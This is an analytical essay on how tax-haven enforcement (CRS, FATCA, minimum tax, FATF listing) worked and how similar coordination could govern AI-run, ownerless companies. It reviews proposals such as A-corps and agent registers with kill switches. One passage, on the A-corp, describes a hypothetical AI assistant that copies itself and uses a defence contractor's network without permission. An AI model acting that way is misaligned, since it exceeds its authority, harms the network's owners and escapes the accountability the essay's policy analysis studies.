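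The evidence that treaties moved deposits is fairly strong, because deposits between banks, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, did not change when countries signed. The evidence on where the money went is weaker, because the shift between havens disappeared in one demanding test that allowed for separate yearly changes in every haven and every depositor country.

Swiss figures give little sign that people also left their money in place and started declaring it. The share of interest that EU residents declared rose after 2006, but no faster in countries that had signed a treaty with Switzerland.

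### Making the banks report

The United States took a different approach in 2010, when Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA). The act requires foreign banks to identify their American clients and report on their accounts every year. If a bank refuses, whoever pays it interest or dividends from the United States must withhold 30 per cent of the payment. A bank that earns $50 million a year on American bonds could lose $15 million, probably far more than it makes from a few hundred secretive clients.

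Because the penalty fell on banks, they had a reason to ask their own governments to relax the secrecy laws that kept them from reporting. Agreements under the act covered 113 countries by 2022, according to *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* (Parrinello, 2026), a review for the EU Tax Observatory, a research institute in Paris.

In 2014 the OECD and the G20 extended automatic reporting to other countries through the Common Reporting Standard (CRS). If a Danish dentist has savings in Jersey, it works as follows:

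1. The dentist tells the Jersey bank where she lives for tax purposes, and the bank checks her answer against its records.
2. Each year the bank reports her balance, interest, dividends and proceeds from selling investments to Jersey's tax authority.
3. Jersey sends the report to Denmark.
4. The Danish tax authority compares it with her tax return.

Tax administrations now exchange information about foreign financial accounts automatically, so Denmark's, for example, doesn't have to suspect a resident of evasion before receiving it. The reports covered about €12.6 trillion of offshore wealth in 2022, and 125 tax administrations were taking part by 2025.

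### Money that left and money that became visible

Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard*, estimated that the CRS reduced foreign deposits in tax havens by 11.5 per cent. They used banking data for 2014 to 2017 and compared havens with other countries, where the new rules gave depositors no reason to withdraw money. They also found that the United States had become attractive to depositors seeking secrecy. It has never joined the CRS, and under its own system it sends other countries much less information than it receives. In an earlier version, Casi, Spengel and Stage (2018) date the shift to when banks elsewhere began collecting information for the CRS.

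An 11.5 per cent fall seems modest compared with the EU Tax Observatory's estimate, based on Danish tax records, that the CRS may have closed about 70 per cent of the gap between the tax Danes owed on offshore wealth and what they paid. Hidden wealth fell to about a third of its earlier level, although the total held offshore did not fall.

Both results can be right, because one measures deposits in havens and the other measures hidden wealth. Suppose Danes keep $100 million in a haven and declare none of it. After the reform, they bring $12 million home, declare another $58 million without moving it, and keep hiding $30 million. The haven's deposits have fallen by 12 per cent, but hidden wealth has fallen by 70 per cent.

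Studies that all measure deposits also disagree about how far they fell. *Will we ever be able to track offshore wealth?* (Bomare and Le Guern Herry, 2022) lists estimates from 11.5 to 31.8 per cent. Some researchers measured the response when governments announced the CRS, and others when countries signed or implemented it. They also studied different countries and periods.

Denmark is probably a favourable case. Its tax authority is capable, and many others lack the staff or the data to use the reports. Parrinello gives several reasons for caution:

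- Reported wealth in tax havens is about 40 per cent below independent estimates of what people hold there.
- Tax offices can match between 82 and 96 per cent of accounts in an individual's own name to a taxpayer. For accounts held through companies that mainly own investments, Denmark and Britain manage about 60 per cent.
- At one Isle of Man bank, smaller firms were responsible for reporting 81 per cent of the wealth that clients from participating countries held there. Some clients controlled the firm that was supposed to report on them.
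- An investor can buy another citizenship, sometimes for as little as $100,000, and have the bank send its reports to the wrong country.

Enforcement by the havens also varied. A 2023 study that Parrinello cites found that strong enforcement increased the return of money by up to 73 per cent, while weak enforcement had no effect.

### How much went into property

The CRS covers financial assets but not land or buildings. The dentist could therefore close her Jersey account and have an offshore company buy a London flat, which would leave no bank balance to report.

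Bomare and Le Guern Herry looked for such purchases in the land records of England and Wales. The records list the foreign company that bought each property but not the person behind the company, so the researchers used leaked documents such as the Panama Papers to work out which havens people from different countries prefer. They then compared purchases by companies from havens popular in countries that had committed to the CRS with purchases by companies from other havens. Purchases by the two groups of companies had followed similar paths for 14 years but diverged soon after governments committed to the CRS.

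By one estimate, the Common Reporting Standard (CRS) sent an extra £16–19 billion into property in England and Wales between 2013 and 2016. The researchers used leaked documents to identify the owners behind 2.8 per cent of the purchases they studied. The largest group of these owners was British residents, who were buying property in their own country through offshore companies.

Displacement is the movement of an activity to an uncovered place or asset in response to a rule, instead of its ending. The displacement rate measures it as a share of what left:

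*displacement rate* = *rise where the rule does not apply* ÷ *fall where it does*.

Bomare and Le Guern Herry multiply their estimate for Britain by five, because Britain accounted for about a fifth of the world's cross-border property deals. This gives £82–94 billion worldwide. To estimate the fall in haven holdings, they take the roughly £3 trillion that residents of 40 early-adopting countries held in havens and apply another study's finding that bank deposits fell by 11 per cent, which gives about £330 billion. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a displacement rate of 25 to 28 per cent. They report 24 to 27 per cent because they used unrounded figures.

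The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If Britain's share of the property market were 30 per cent instead of 20, the rate would be only 16 to 19 per cent. Other studies' estimates of the fall in deposits give rates from 8 to 26 per cent. Parrinello reports that about 9 per cent of the money that left tax havens went into British property alone, whereas the 2022 figures imply 5 or 6 per cent. Multiplying 9 per cent by five would give a worldwide rate of 45 per cent.

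All these figures cover only property, so total displacement was higher if money also moved to American banks. Even so, the CRS probably did better than the 2009 treaties. Total haven deposits hardly changed after those treaties, which suggests a displacement rate close to 100 per cent, although the financial crisis makes that comparison rough. The displacement rate also leaves out money that stayed where it was and became taxable, and the Danish evidence suggests this was the CRS's main achievement.

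Britain later narrowed the gap in property with its 2022 register of the people behind foreign companies that own land. *The End of Londongrad?* (Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi, 2025) found that the register reduced investment from tax havens, even when the analysis excluded havens favoured by Russians, where sanctions might have had an effect. It found no strong evidence that buyers had switched to suspicious British companies instead. Some owners still kept their names hidden.

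### A tax that the haven can keep

Information about bank accounts does little to stop a multinational company from lawfully booking its profits in a low-tax country. More than 130 countries and territories agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15 per cent for groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million, and the first of them began applying it in 2024.

Suppose a French group books $100 million of profit in a haven that taxes it at 5 per cent. Leaving aside an allowance for local staff and equipment, the group owes another $10 million. The haven can collect it first, through a domestic top-up tax. If the haven does not, France can collect it from the parent company. If France had not adopted the rules, other countries where the group operates could collect it.

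The haven can no longer attract the French group by undercutting other countries, because any tax it gives up goes to another government. It does better to collect the $10 million itself. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one at 15 per cent for large groups in 2025. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Bermuda, Guernsey and Jersey now expect large windfalls, despite earlier fears that companies would leave. This fits Kanbur and Keen's finding that a minimum tax can raise revenue in the small country as well as the large one. Speck asks whether governments will now compete through other incentives, such as subsidies delivered through the tax system.

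The United States has since won an exemption from part of the system. In June 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt American corporate groups on the grounds that American law already taxed their profits adequately, according to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two side by side system and new safe harbors* (2026). Congress had considered a retaliatory tax, Section 899, which the accounting firm Grant Thornton describes as part of the background to the deal. On January 5, 2026, the 147 countries and territories in the OECD's tax forum adopted rules to carry out the exemption.

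For financial years from 2026, the parent's country and other countries can no longer collect the top-up tax from an eligible group. A country can apply for its groups to qualify if its tax system meets the conditions, but the accounting firm RSM notes that only the United States did so when the rules came out. American groups still have to comply for 2024 and 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *‘Side by Side’ Global Tax Deal Tests Pillar Two’s Staying Power* (2026).

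Domestic top-up taxes survive, and the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* calls them a primary way of protecting local tax bases. If the group in the example were American, the haven could therefore still collect the $10 million, but if it chose not to, no other country could do so under the minimum-tax rules. The group would owe only the American tax on foreign profits, which lets a group average low taxes in one country with high taxes in another. A haven whose customers are mostly American now has some reason to drop its top-up tax, while one with mostly European customers would be giving up revenue that other countries could then collect.

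Zorka Milin and Thomas Georges of the FACT Coalition, which campaigns against tax havens, argue in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax* that the exemption weakens the minimum tax but is better than abandoning it. They call the result "fragmented and flawed". The countries have agreed to review the evidence on whether the arrangement gives some groups an unfair advantage. That review will be more useful if it tracks where American groups book their profits, since the incentive to move profits has only just changed.

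### Today's lists and crypto-asset reporting

The OECD removed the last names from its list of uncooperative havens in 2009. It now relies on peer reviews, in which officials from other countries assess how well each place exchanges information. The EU has kept its own blacklist since 2017 and normally revises it twice a year. In October 2025 it had 11 names, including Panama, Russia, Vanuatu and three American territories. Member states apply extra taxes or checks to some dealings with listed places. The EU does not assess its own members for the list and has never listed the United States, so its pressure falls mainly on places with little power to retaliate.

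Crypto-assets were another gap in the CRS. A newer standard, the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework, requires crypto exchanges and similar businesses to report who their customers are and what they trade. Britain and most EU countries required businesses to start collecting this information in January 2026 and are due to share it with other countries for the first time in 2027. According to Parrinello, seventy-five countries had committed to the framework by January 2026. Parrinello gives 2027 as the starting date and 2028 for the first exchanges of information, which fits the countries that are joining later. Fifty countries have also committed to exchanging information on property.

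The framework depends on businesses to file reports. If the Danish dentist buys bitcoin through an exchange, the exchange will report her. If she then moves the coins to a wallet whose key only she has, no business holds them for her, and later payments from that wallet may go unreported. Someone might report her when she sells the coins for ordinary money, but not if she spends them directly with a merchant who accepts them.

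### Why some pressure worked

| Campaign | What it required | Who lost by refusing | A way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD list, 2000 | Havens to promise reforms | Havens, if OECD members acted | Promise and delay |
| G20 treaties, 2009 | Havens to sign 12 treaties | Havens | Move money to a haven without a treaty |
| FATCA, 2010 | Banks to report American clients | Banks | Buy property |
| CRS, 2014 | Banks to report foreign clients | Havens, and banks where governments enforced it | Use American accounts or buy property |
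| Minimum tax, 2021 | Large groups to pay 15 per cent | Havens, which lost the revenue to other countries | Have an American parent company |

A powerful sponsor mattered most at the start of each campaign. The first campaign lost much of its force when the United States withdrew its support. In the second, every haven made commitments within days of the G20's threat of sanctions. But sanctions on a haven are blunt, and governments hesitate to use them. The American penalty on banks was more credible because it applied automatically, without an official having to start a dispute with another country.

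The campaigns also left gaps because their sponsor, the United States, was powerful enough to avoid some of the rules. It could make foreign banks report on Americans without joining the system under which banks report on other countries' residents, and it could later exempt its own companies from most of the minimum tax. No other government had comparable power to make it accept the same rules.

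Automatic reporting explains much of the difference between 2009 and 2014. The treaties worked only if a tax office already knew whom to suspect, while the CRS provides the names. Its remaining gaps are mostly in what it covers and who must report, so they are easier to fix than the treaties' weakness. Governments have already started closing those gaps for crypto-assets and property.

### When there is no owner to tax

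These methods would work reasonably well on a human-owned company that AI runs. The owner lives in some country, has savings or a salary there, and can go to prison for lying to its tax office. With a report from a foreign bank, that country can tax the owner even if it has no influence over the state that chartered the company.

An ownerless company breaks the chain of tax reporting at the first step, because it has no owner to tell the bank where she lives for tax purposes. If the bank has to identify a person behind the company, it names a senior manager, as it does under anti-money-laundering rules. If that manager is a nominee director in Panama, the bank sends Panama a report about money the director does not own, and the country that banned AI ownership receives no information.

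Often the bank would not have to check who is behind the company. The CRS treats a company as "active" if less than half of its income comes from sources such as interest, dividends and rent, and less than half of its assets produce such income. Banks do not report the people behind active companies, on the theory that real businesses are hard to move. An AI-run company that earns €600,000 a year from writing subtitles and €20,000 in interest would normally be active. It would lose that status if it saved its earnings until investments made up half of its assets. Banks would therefore have to check who is behind an AI-run business only once it had built up the kind of wealth that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

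The aims also differ. A tax office is satisfied if the dentist leaves her savings in Jersey, declares them and pays, as many Danes seem to have done. A state that bans AI systems from owning businesses cannot settle for disclosure, because disclosure doesn't change who owns the company. Under the CRS, people could easily comply without moving their money, but under a ban on AI ownership, a company with no human owner would have to change its structure, close or move.

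Havens can gain revenue from the minimum tax, but a jurisdiction that stopped chartering AI-run companies would lose the fees they pay. The tax also would not apply to most of these companies, since few are likely to have €750 million in revenue.

Governments would find it harder to tell whether a ban was working than whether the tax treaties had worked. Suppose that after a ban the number of AI-run companies fell by 400 in the restricting state and rose by 100 in a host state because of it, a displacement rate of 25 per cent. Johannesen and Zucman could make this kind of comparison because banks had recorded depositors' countries for years before the treaties. Company registers do not record whether an AI system makes a company's decisions, so nobody could calculate the fall or the rise.

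## How international coordination could close the gap

A country can ban AI-controlled companies on its own territory but cannot stop another country from chartering them. Governments could try to close this gap together in four ways. They could stop host states from granting the charters, agree not to recognise the resulting companies, set conditions on access to customers and banks, or require every company worldwide to have a responsible human.

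### Four points of intervention

Suppose an island charters an ownerless company whose AI system writes product manuals for manufacturers in Germany and the United States. Each kind of agreement would affect the company differently.

| Agreement | Who must agree | What officials must check | What a holdout gains | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charters | Every possible host | Company laws and registers | Fees from companies that other hosts refuse | One host stays open, or companies register without mentioning AI |
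| No recognition | Countries where the company trades or owns assets | Whether AI controls a foreign company | Business for local firms that can deal with it safely | The company stays out of court by taking payment in advance |
| Conditions on markets and banks | The largest markets and banking systems | Who answers for the company, or how it behaves | Customers whom other banks turn away | Nominees and cryptocurrency |
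| A responsible human everywhere | Every host, unless large markets enforce the rule | Whether the human can really stop the AI | Fees from companies that want no human | The human signs whatever the AI proposes |

A ban on chartering ownerless companies would address the problem where those companies are formed. Anyone could see whether a host jurisdiction openly offered such charters, because statutes are public. Finding AI-controlled companies registered as ordinary LLCs would be much harder, especially in a state that never meant to allow them.

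An agreement not to recognise the companies needs fewer countries to sign it, but it could leave injured customers without a remedy. If German law does not recognise the manual company, a customer injured because of a bad manual cannot sue it. Governments could avoid this by rejecting the company's claims while still allowing claims against it. Even then, the agreement would have little effect on a company that collected its fees in advance, because it would seldom need to go to court.

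Only a few large economies need to agree on conditions for access, as was the case with port-state control. A bank in a holdout country could accept customers that other banks refused, but it could then lose its accounts at foreign banks.

Most governments could accept a rule requiring a responsible human, since many already have something like it. Officials can easily check that a name is on file, but that doesn't prove the person has any power over the AI system. A better test would be to have the person halt the system while an inspector watches.

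Access conditions and the human requirement would work best together. If Germany and the United States admitted only companies with a human who could stop the AI, the manual company would have to find such a person or lose its customers, even if the island agreed to nothing.

### Why the last haven costs the most to close

A campaign against charters gets harder as it succeeds. *Fighting Multiple Tax Havens* (Elsayyad and Konrad, 2010) models a government that pays two competing tax havens to close. The paper uses payments for simplicity, but threats could have the same effect, although carrying them out would also burden the government.

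Their model is about savings, but it also works for companies. Suppose a country has 1,000 AI-run companies owned by residents, and it charges each a levy of $25,000 a year, the highest that is politically feasible. Eight hundred would never leave. Another 80 would consider moving only to Island A, perhaps because they know its legal system, and 40 would consider moving only to Island B. The remaining 80 would go wherever is cheapest. Companies that can move do so if an island they would consider charges a fee no higher than the levy.

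Island A can earn $2 million by charging its 80 loyal customers the full $25,000. It would earn the same from 160 customers at $12,500, so it never charges less than that. Island B can therefore undercut it at just under $12,500, win all 120 companies open to it and earn about $1.5 million. Neither island can settle on a fixed price, because the other would undercut it, but these are their average earnings. In general, if *t* is the levy, *a* and *b* are the numbers of loyal customers (with *a* the larger) and *m* is the number of companies that go wherever is cheapest, the islands earn

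*at* and *at*(*b* + *m*)/(*a* + *m*).

An island with no competitor charges everyone the full $25,000.

| $ million a year | Island A | Island B |
|---|---|---|
| Both open | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Only A open | 4.0 | Closed |
| Only B open | Closed | 3.0 |

The government could make a joint offer that pays neither island unless both close. Each would then compare the payment with what it earns under competition, so the total cost would be $3.5 million a year. If the government instead closed Island A first for $2 million, Island B would become a monopoly and want $3 million, for a total of $5 million. Starting with Island B would cost $5.5 million in total. A government that has to close havens one at a time should therefore start with the most successful one.

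Whether closing them is worthwhile depends on how much the government needs revenue. Suppose each dollar of the levy is worth $1.25 to the country, because raising the money through other taxes would do some economic damage. Closing both islands would be worth up to $3.8 million a year, enough to cover the joint offer but not the separate ones. Closing only Island A would leave the country worse off than doing nothing. The $2 million payment would bring back $2 million in levies, but without competition on fees, the companies that can move would pay $1.5 million more in total. Elsayyad and Konrad show that separate offers are never worthwhile in their model.

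A joint offer can also fail, because an island that expects the other to refuse has no reason to accept. The government can fix this by promising a small sum to an island that accepts alone.

The model underestimates the prospects for coordination on AI charters in one respect. A state that bans AI-controlled companies wants fewer of them, and closing Island A would bring 80 companies back under its law, even if doing so made no financial sense. If the companies have no owners, higher island fees also cost the state's residents nothing directly.

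In another respect, the model is too optimistic, because it assumes a fixed number of havens. A third island could copy the statute, perhaps hoping to be paid to stop, an incentive that penalties don't create.

Timing may matter as much as the size of the penalty. Konrad and Stolper, in *Coordination and the Fight Against Tax Havens*, treat a haven's survival as a coordination game between the haven and its investors. If investors expect the haven to resist foreign pressure, they bring enough business to make resistance worthwhile. If they expect it to give in, they stay away, and it has little reason to resist. An ownerless company would be especially sensitive to these expectations, since losing its charter could mean losing everything. Governments would therefore find it easiest to threaten hosts now, before any of them depends on the fees.

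### The Financial Action Task Force as a template

One organisation already gets most of the world's governments to change their company and banking rules at roughly the same time. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989, sets the international standards against money laundering. Its network covers more than 200 jurisdictions, according to FATF (2026). The process has four stages:

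1. FATF adopts standards, and governments put them into national law.
2. Officials from other countries evaluate each country's laws and results. Under the current round, the country then receives a list of reforms to complete within three years.
3. A country with serious weaknesses goes on the "grey list" and commits itself to an action plan with deadlines.
4. A country with grave weaknesses that does not fix them can go on the "black list". FATF asks its members to check dealings with such a country more closely and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures.

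For North Korea, the countermeasures include ending relationships with its banks and closing their foreign branches. The grey list is much longer, and its consequences are milder. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) named 22 places in June, including the British Virgin Islands, a major centre for registering offshore companies. In October FATF removed four places, including Monaco, and warned Vietnam about its slow progress, according to *International cooperation* (2026) by Finland's financial regulator, FIN-FSA.

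A standard for AI-controlled companies could go through the same stages. FATF might require every company to have a human who can stop its AI system, and evaluators could ask a host to show how its registry checks this. A host that refused would risk being listed, even if no single country was willing to start a dispute with it.

### What listing costs a country

Banks often do less business with grey-listed countries, because checking payments from them takes more work and a mistake could bring a fine. They do this even though FATF, as FIN-FSA points out, does not require extra checks on customers from these countries and tells banks not to cut off whole classes of customers.

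Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, tried to separate the effect of being listed by FATF from the problems that led to the listing. They compared money flows with the levels expected from economic conditions, and looked for sudden changes on the day FATF published its decision. Banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. Countries recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss after leaving the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

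For an island with an annual output of $4 billion, this would mean $13–26 million less coming in each quarter. That loss is not directly comparable to charter fees of perhaps $10 million a year, because the fees are income and much of the lost inflow would be deposits and investments that belonged to somebody else.

Other estimates vary widely. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, found a large fall in capital inflows, averaging 7.6 per cent of GDP according to White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing*. White & Case also describes a study of international payment messages, which found that listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer payments, with no matching fall in the payments they sent.

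The study most relevant to possible hosts is less encouraging. In a 2009 paper described by Lagarda and Verastegui, Robert Kudrle examined 38 tax havens from 2000 to 2007 and found little systematic sign that listing reduced their share of offshore banking. However, older studies often used yearly figures, which can hide a sudden drop, and Lagarda and Verastegui found the largest effects in economies open to trade and foreign capital, as small hosts usually are. Listing would probably hurt a host, but the evidence doesn't show that it would hurt enough to make the host give up a profitable register.

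### Where FATF's leverage runs out

FATF's treatment of decentralised finance (DeFi), financial services that run on smart contracts without a bank or broker, suggests how it might approach an AI system with no owner. FATF says its standards apply to a DeFi service if a natural or legal person has control or sufficient influence over it. Unlock Blockchain explains that the standards still cover a service whose controllers are unidentified, but not one that nobody controls.

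An AI system that ran such a service without a company might escape the standards, because the system is not a person. If it ran the service through a chartered company, the standards would apply, because the company would be a legal person. A charter would make the business easier to regulate, as President Milei argued. But a rule that accepts any "legal person" as the controller does not guarantee that a human controls the company.

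Governments have also been slow to apply the DeFi rules. Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF targeted report on regulatory challenges from DeFi* (2026) reports that 132 of 143 jurisdictions had not applied the standards to the DeFi services that the standards cover, and only two of 142 had licensed or registered such a service.

Rules for foreign crypto firms come closer to the market conditions that could apply to AI-run companies. More than a third of the jurisdictions with licensing systems require some crypto firms based abroad to get a local licence, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF publishes targeted update on implementation of the FATF standards* (2026). But enforcement is often missing here too. Almost half of the jurisdictions that legally require crypto firms to pass on the names of senders and recipients have not yet taken any supervisory or enforcement action over it. A new standard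 on AI control would probably take years to affect what registries and banks do.

FATF has the most leverage over small states that depend on foreign banks. It has very little over the United States, which issues the dollar and has never been grey-listed. If Delaware or Wyoming became the main place to register AI-controlled companies, the threat of grey-listing would have little effect.

FATF's purpose also limits what it could do. It could reasonably demand to know who controls a company, because criminals hide behind companies. A company that openly declares that AI runs it is not hiding who controls it, so governments that object to AI systems accumulating wealth would need a different justification or a different organisation.

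### The A-corp

Some proposals would have governments coordinate on identifying AI agents rather than on which charters to ban. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with a household that asks its AI assistant to speed up its internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and brings in systems from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because something in the group has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the systems no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection.

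Arbel and colleagues argue that the law needs to connect each action to a human, and also to tell AI agents apart so that a penalty affects the agent that caused the harm. To solve both problems, they propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans own and AI systems run. The A-corp must disclose its owners, and a change of owner takes effect only when the register shows it. Everything done in the company's name needs a digital certificate. A supplier could check the certificate almost instantly and see, for example, that the agent may not spend more than $10,000.

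They expect the A-corp's property to make it possible to tell agents apart. An AI manager that shares its certificate with a system that has other aims may lose the company's money, and with it the computing power both systems need to run. Managers therefore have a reason to admit only systems that share their goals, and companies whose managers choose badly go broke. Over time, the surviving A-corps should behave like single agents that respond to fines. This is a prediction about AI systems that hardly exist yet, and the authors accept that many A-corps would fail first.

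Arbel and colleagues don't think businesses would adopt the scheme widely enough by choice. Some people can't check an AI agent's credentials before it harms them, such as a pedestrian hit by a vehicle, and others, such as money launderers, would prefer not to check. Arbel and colleagues would therefore require AI agents that do significant business to act through an A-corp, and businesses to verify the agents they deal with. A business that failed to verify an agent could share the liability, and unregistered agents could lose access to ordinary finance.

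The duty on businesses could still work if the host country ignored the scheme. Whatever the island allowed, the manual company would need A-corp credentials to sell to a German manufacturer that obeyed the law. Arbel and colleagues expect countries will eventually have to recognise one another's A-corps, subject to minimum standards. They think that until then, major economies that acted alone would give others a strong reason to follow.

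The weak point is distinguishing AI agents from people. People acting for themselves would face no new checks, so an unregistered AI system could pose as a person. The manual company could also claim to employ human writers. Using false credentials would be a crime, but if the company has no owner, there is nobody to imprison for it.

The A-corp would do more to satisfy people who object to ownerless companies than people who fear that humans will lose control of the economy. Arbel and colleagues answer that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, and that voters could restrict what A-corps do. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about states that depend on AI taxes gives reason to doubt that these measures would last. No company form can resolve this disagreement, because it is about politics.

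### Two-tier companies and a register of agents

Brensing's two-tier structure, in which a human-controlled holding company owns companies that AI runs, would do less against an uncooperative host. A willing founder could use it to organise a business, but it puts no duty on anyone else. The island could allow AI-run companies with no human above them, and nothing in the plan would keep those companies out of other markets. Brensing describes a similar design by Okuno and Okuno that has the same limit. In that design, one LLC looks after an AI model, and each use of the model has separate assets and debts. Governments could require companies to adopt either structure before opening a bank account, but the protection would then come from the banking requirement.

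In the newest proposal, *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026), Blycha, Myint and colleagues would register every AI agent as a legal object tied to at least one identified legal person. Software would check the agent's actions against machine-readable legal terms as it acted, and withdrawing the agent's authority would serve as a "legal kill switch". They would make registration a condition of taking part in the economy, and argue that organisations should admit only registered agents.

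Like the A-corp, this could work without the host's help, because the customer would turn the agent away. An AI system with no legal person behind it could not register. But a company is also a legal person, so if the island's register lists the manual company as the AI system's owner, the entry is complete without naming a human. To close that gap, the register would have to trace ownership to a human, as Ohio's bill would have to do for its rule on who owns an AI system's earnings.

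Blycha and colleagues count participants outside the framework as one of its limits. They also warn that unregistered agents able to copy themselves could cause broad economic instability, and those agents are the least likely to apply for registration.

### What international texts say about AI ownership

No treaty appears to specify whether an AI system may own property. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which binds the countries that ratify it, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law but has no article on legal personality. The OECD's 2019 principles and the G20 principles based on them make people and organisations accountable for AI but do not address whether AI itself could be accountable. The UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution on safe and trustworthy AI does not address ownership either.

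UNESCO comes closest to a common position. In its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, it tells governments that responsibility must always lie with natural or legal persons, and that AI systems should not have legal personality. The text is explicit on this point, although Brensing includes it among those that leave the question out. The recommendation isn't binding, however, and it has the same gap as the register, because a company with no owner is also a legal person.

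The UN's work on trade law has made AI commerce easier without giving AI legal status. Under a 2005 convention on electronic communications, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed what an automated system did. A 2024 UN model law on automated contracting generally attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses it. An AI-run company could benefit from both, since the company would be the user.

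Governments that wanted an agreement could start from the UNESCO text, but they would have to change its wording to require that a *human being* be responsible. A rule requiring only a responsible *person* would not exclude the ownerless company.

### What the United States and China would accept

An agreement without the United States would leave out the largest source of company charters and the dollar, which gives banking rules their force. American company law is mostly state law, so Congress would have to override Delaware and Wyoming, and a treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The federal government has also preferred rules that bind others more than itself, as its exemptions from the minimum tax and ownership reporting suggest. Its interest in AI-run companies would depend less on charter fees than on whether American developers wanted to sell the systems that run them.

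China would give up less by requiring a responsible human. Every Chinese company already has a legal representative, a named individual whom officials can penalise for what the company does. China's AI ethics norms also treat AI systems as tools under human control, as Brensing notes. A ruling party that wants to know who is in charge of every large organisation has little reason to want companies that nobody owns. China might still refuse to let a body under American influence judge its company registers.

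Each government would also worry about falling behind. If companies managed by unsupervised AI turned out to be much cheaper to run, a country that banned them would lose business to one that allowed them. A rule that requires only a named human costs almost nothing, so both countries could accept it without much fear. Real limits on what AI may decide would cost more, and checking them would require letting foreign inspectors examine commercial AI systems.

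Both would therefore most readily sign the agreement that changes least. It would usefully give victims and prosecutors a person to pursue, but that person could still approve everything the AI system proposed. Large markets could also require companies that sell there to meet stricter conditions.

### The case for leaving the gap open

Almost nobody has experience of AI-controlled companies, so a worldwide rule would rest mainly on predictions. If one country bans them and another admits them, people can compare the results. A mistaken worldwide ban may last for decades because there would be no such comparison to expose the mistake, and because a treaty is harder to repeal than a state law.

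If Salib and Goldstein are right that property gives AI systems a reason to keep the peace, an effective worldwide ban could be a serious mistake, because it would remove that reason everywhere. But one careless host jurisdiction could do harm far beyond its borders. The case for letting jurisdictions experiment is therefore strongest for small companies that a court can close, and weakest for systems that can copy themselves and hold money that no court can reach.

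There may be another reason to tolerate offshore havens. Elsayyad and Konrad mention economists who think tax havens can help high-tax countries, because mobile firms pay less while firms that cannot move still pay the full rate. An offshore option for AI-run companies could similarly let a country keep a strict rule for most businesses without losing the few that would otherwise fight it. That is acceptable if the rule is meant to limit how common such companies become, but not if a single one could cause a disaster.

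The last argument concerns the AI systems themselves. Brensing thinks that uncertainty about whether AI systems have interests calls for options between complete control and complete exclusion, but does not oblige anyone to recognise them as persons. He also separates what people owe an AI system from what legal powers it should have. That separation weakens the case for offshore charters, because the manual company's charter protects the company, while the AI system inside it remains property that the company could sell or delete. The possibility that AI systems have interests is a better reason to allow the rules to be revised than to preserve any one island's register.

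An agreement could expire after ten years unless governments renewed it, and it could let states charter AI-run companies in licensed trials if they published the results and admitted foreign inspectors. Host states would also have less reason to stay outside the agreement if they could collect some fees lawfully. Delaware's proposed 30-month trial could qualify, since every company in it would have an owner and officials could suspend any of them. The island's manual company could qualify only if a human were given the power to switch it off.
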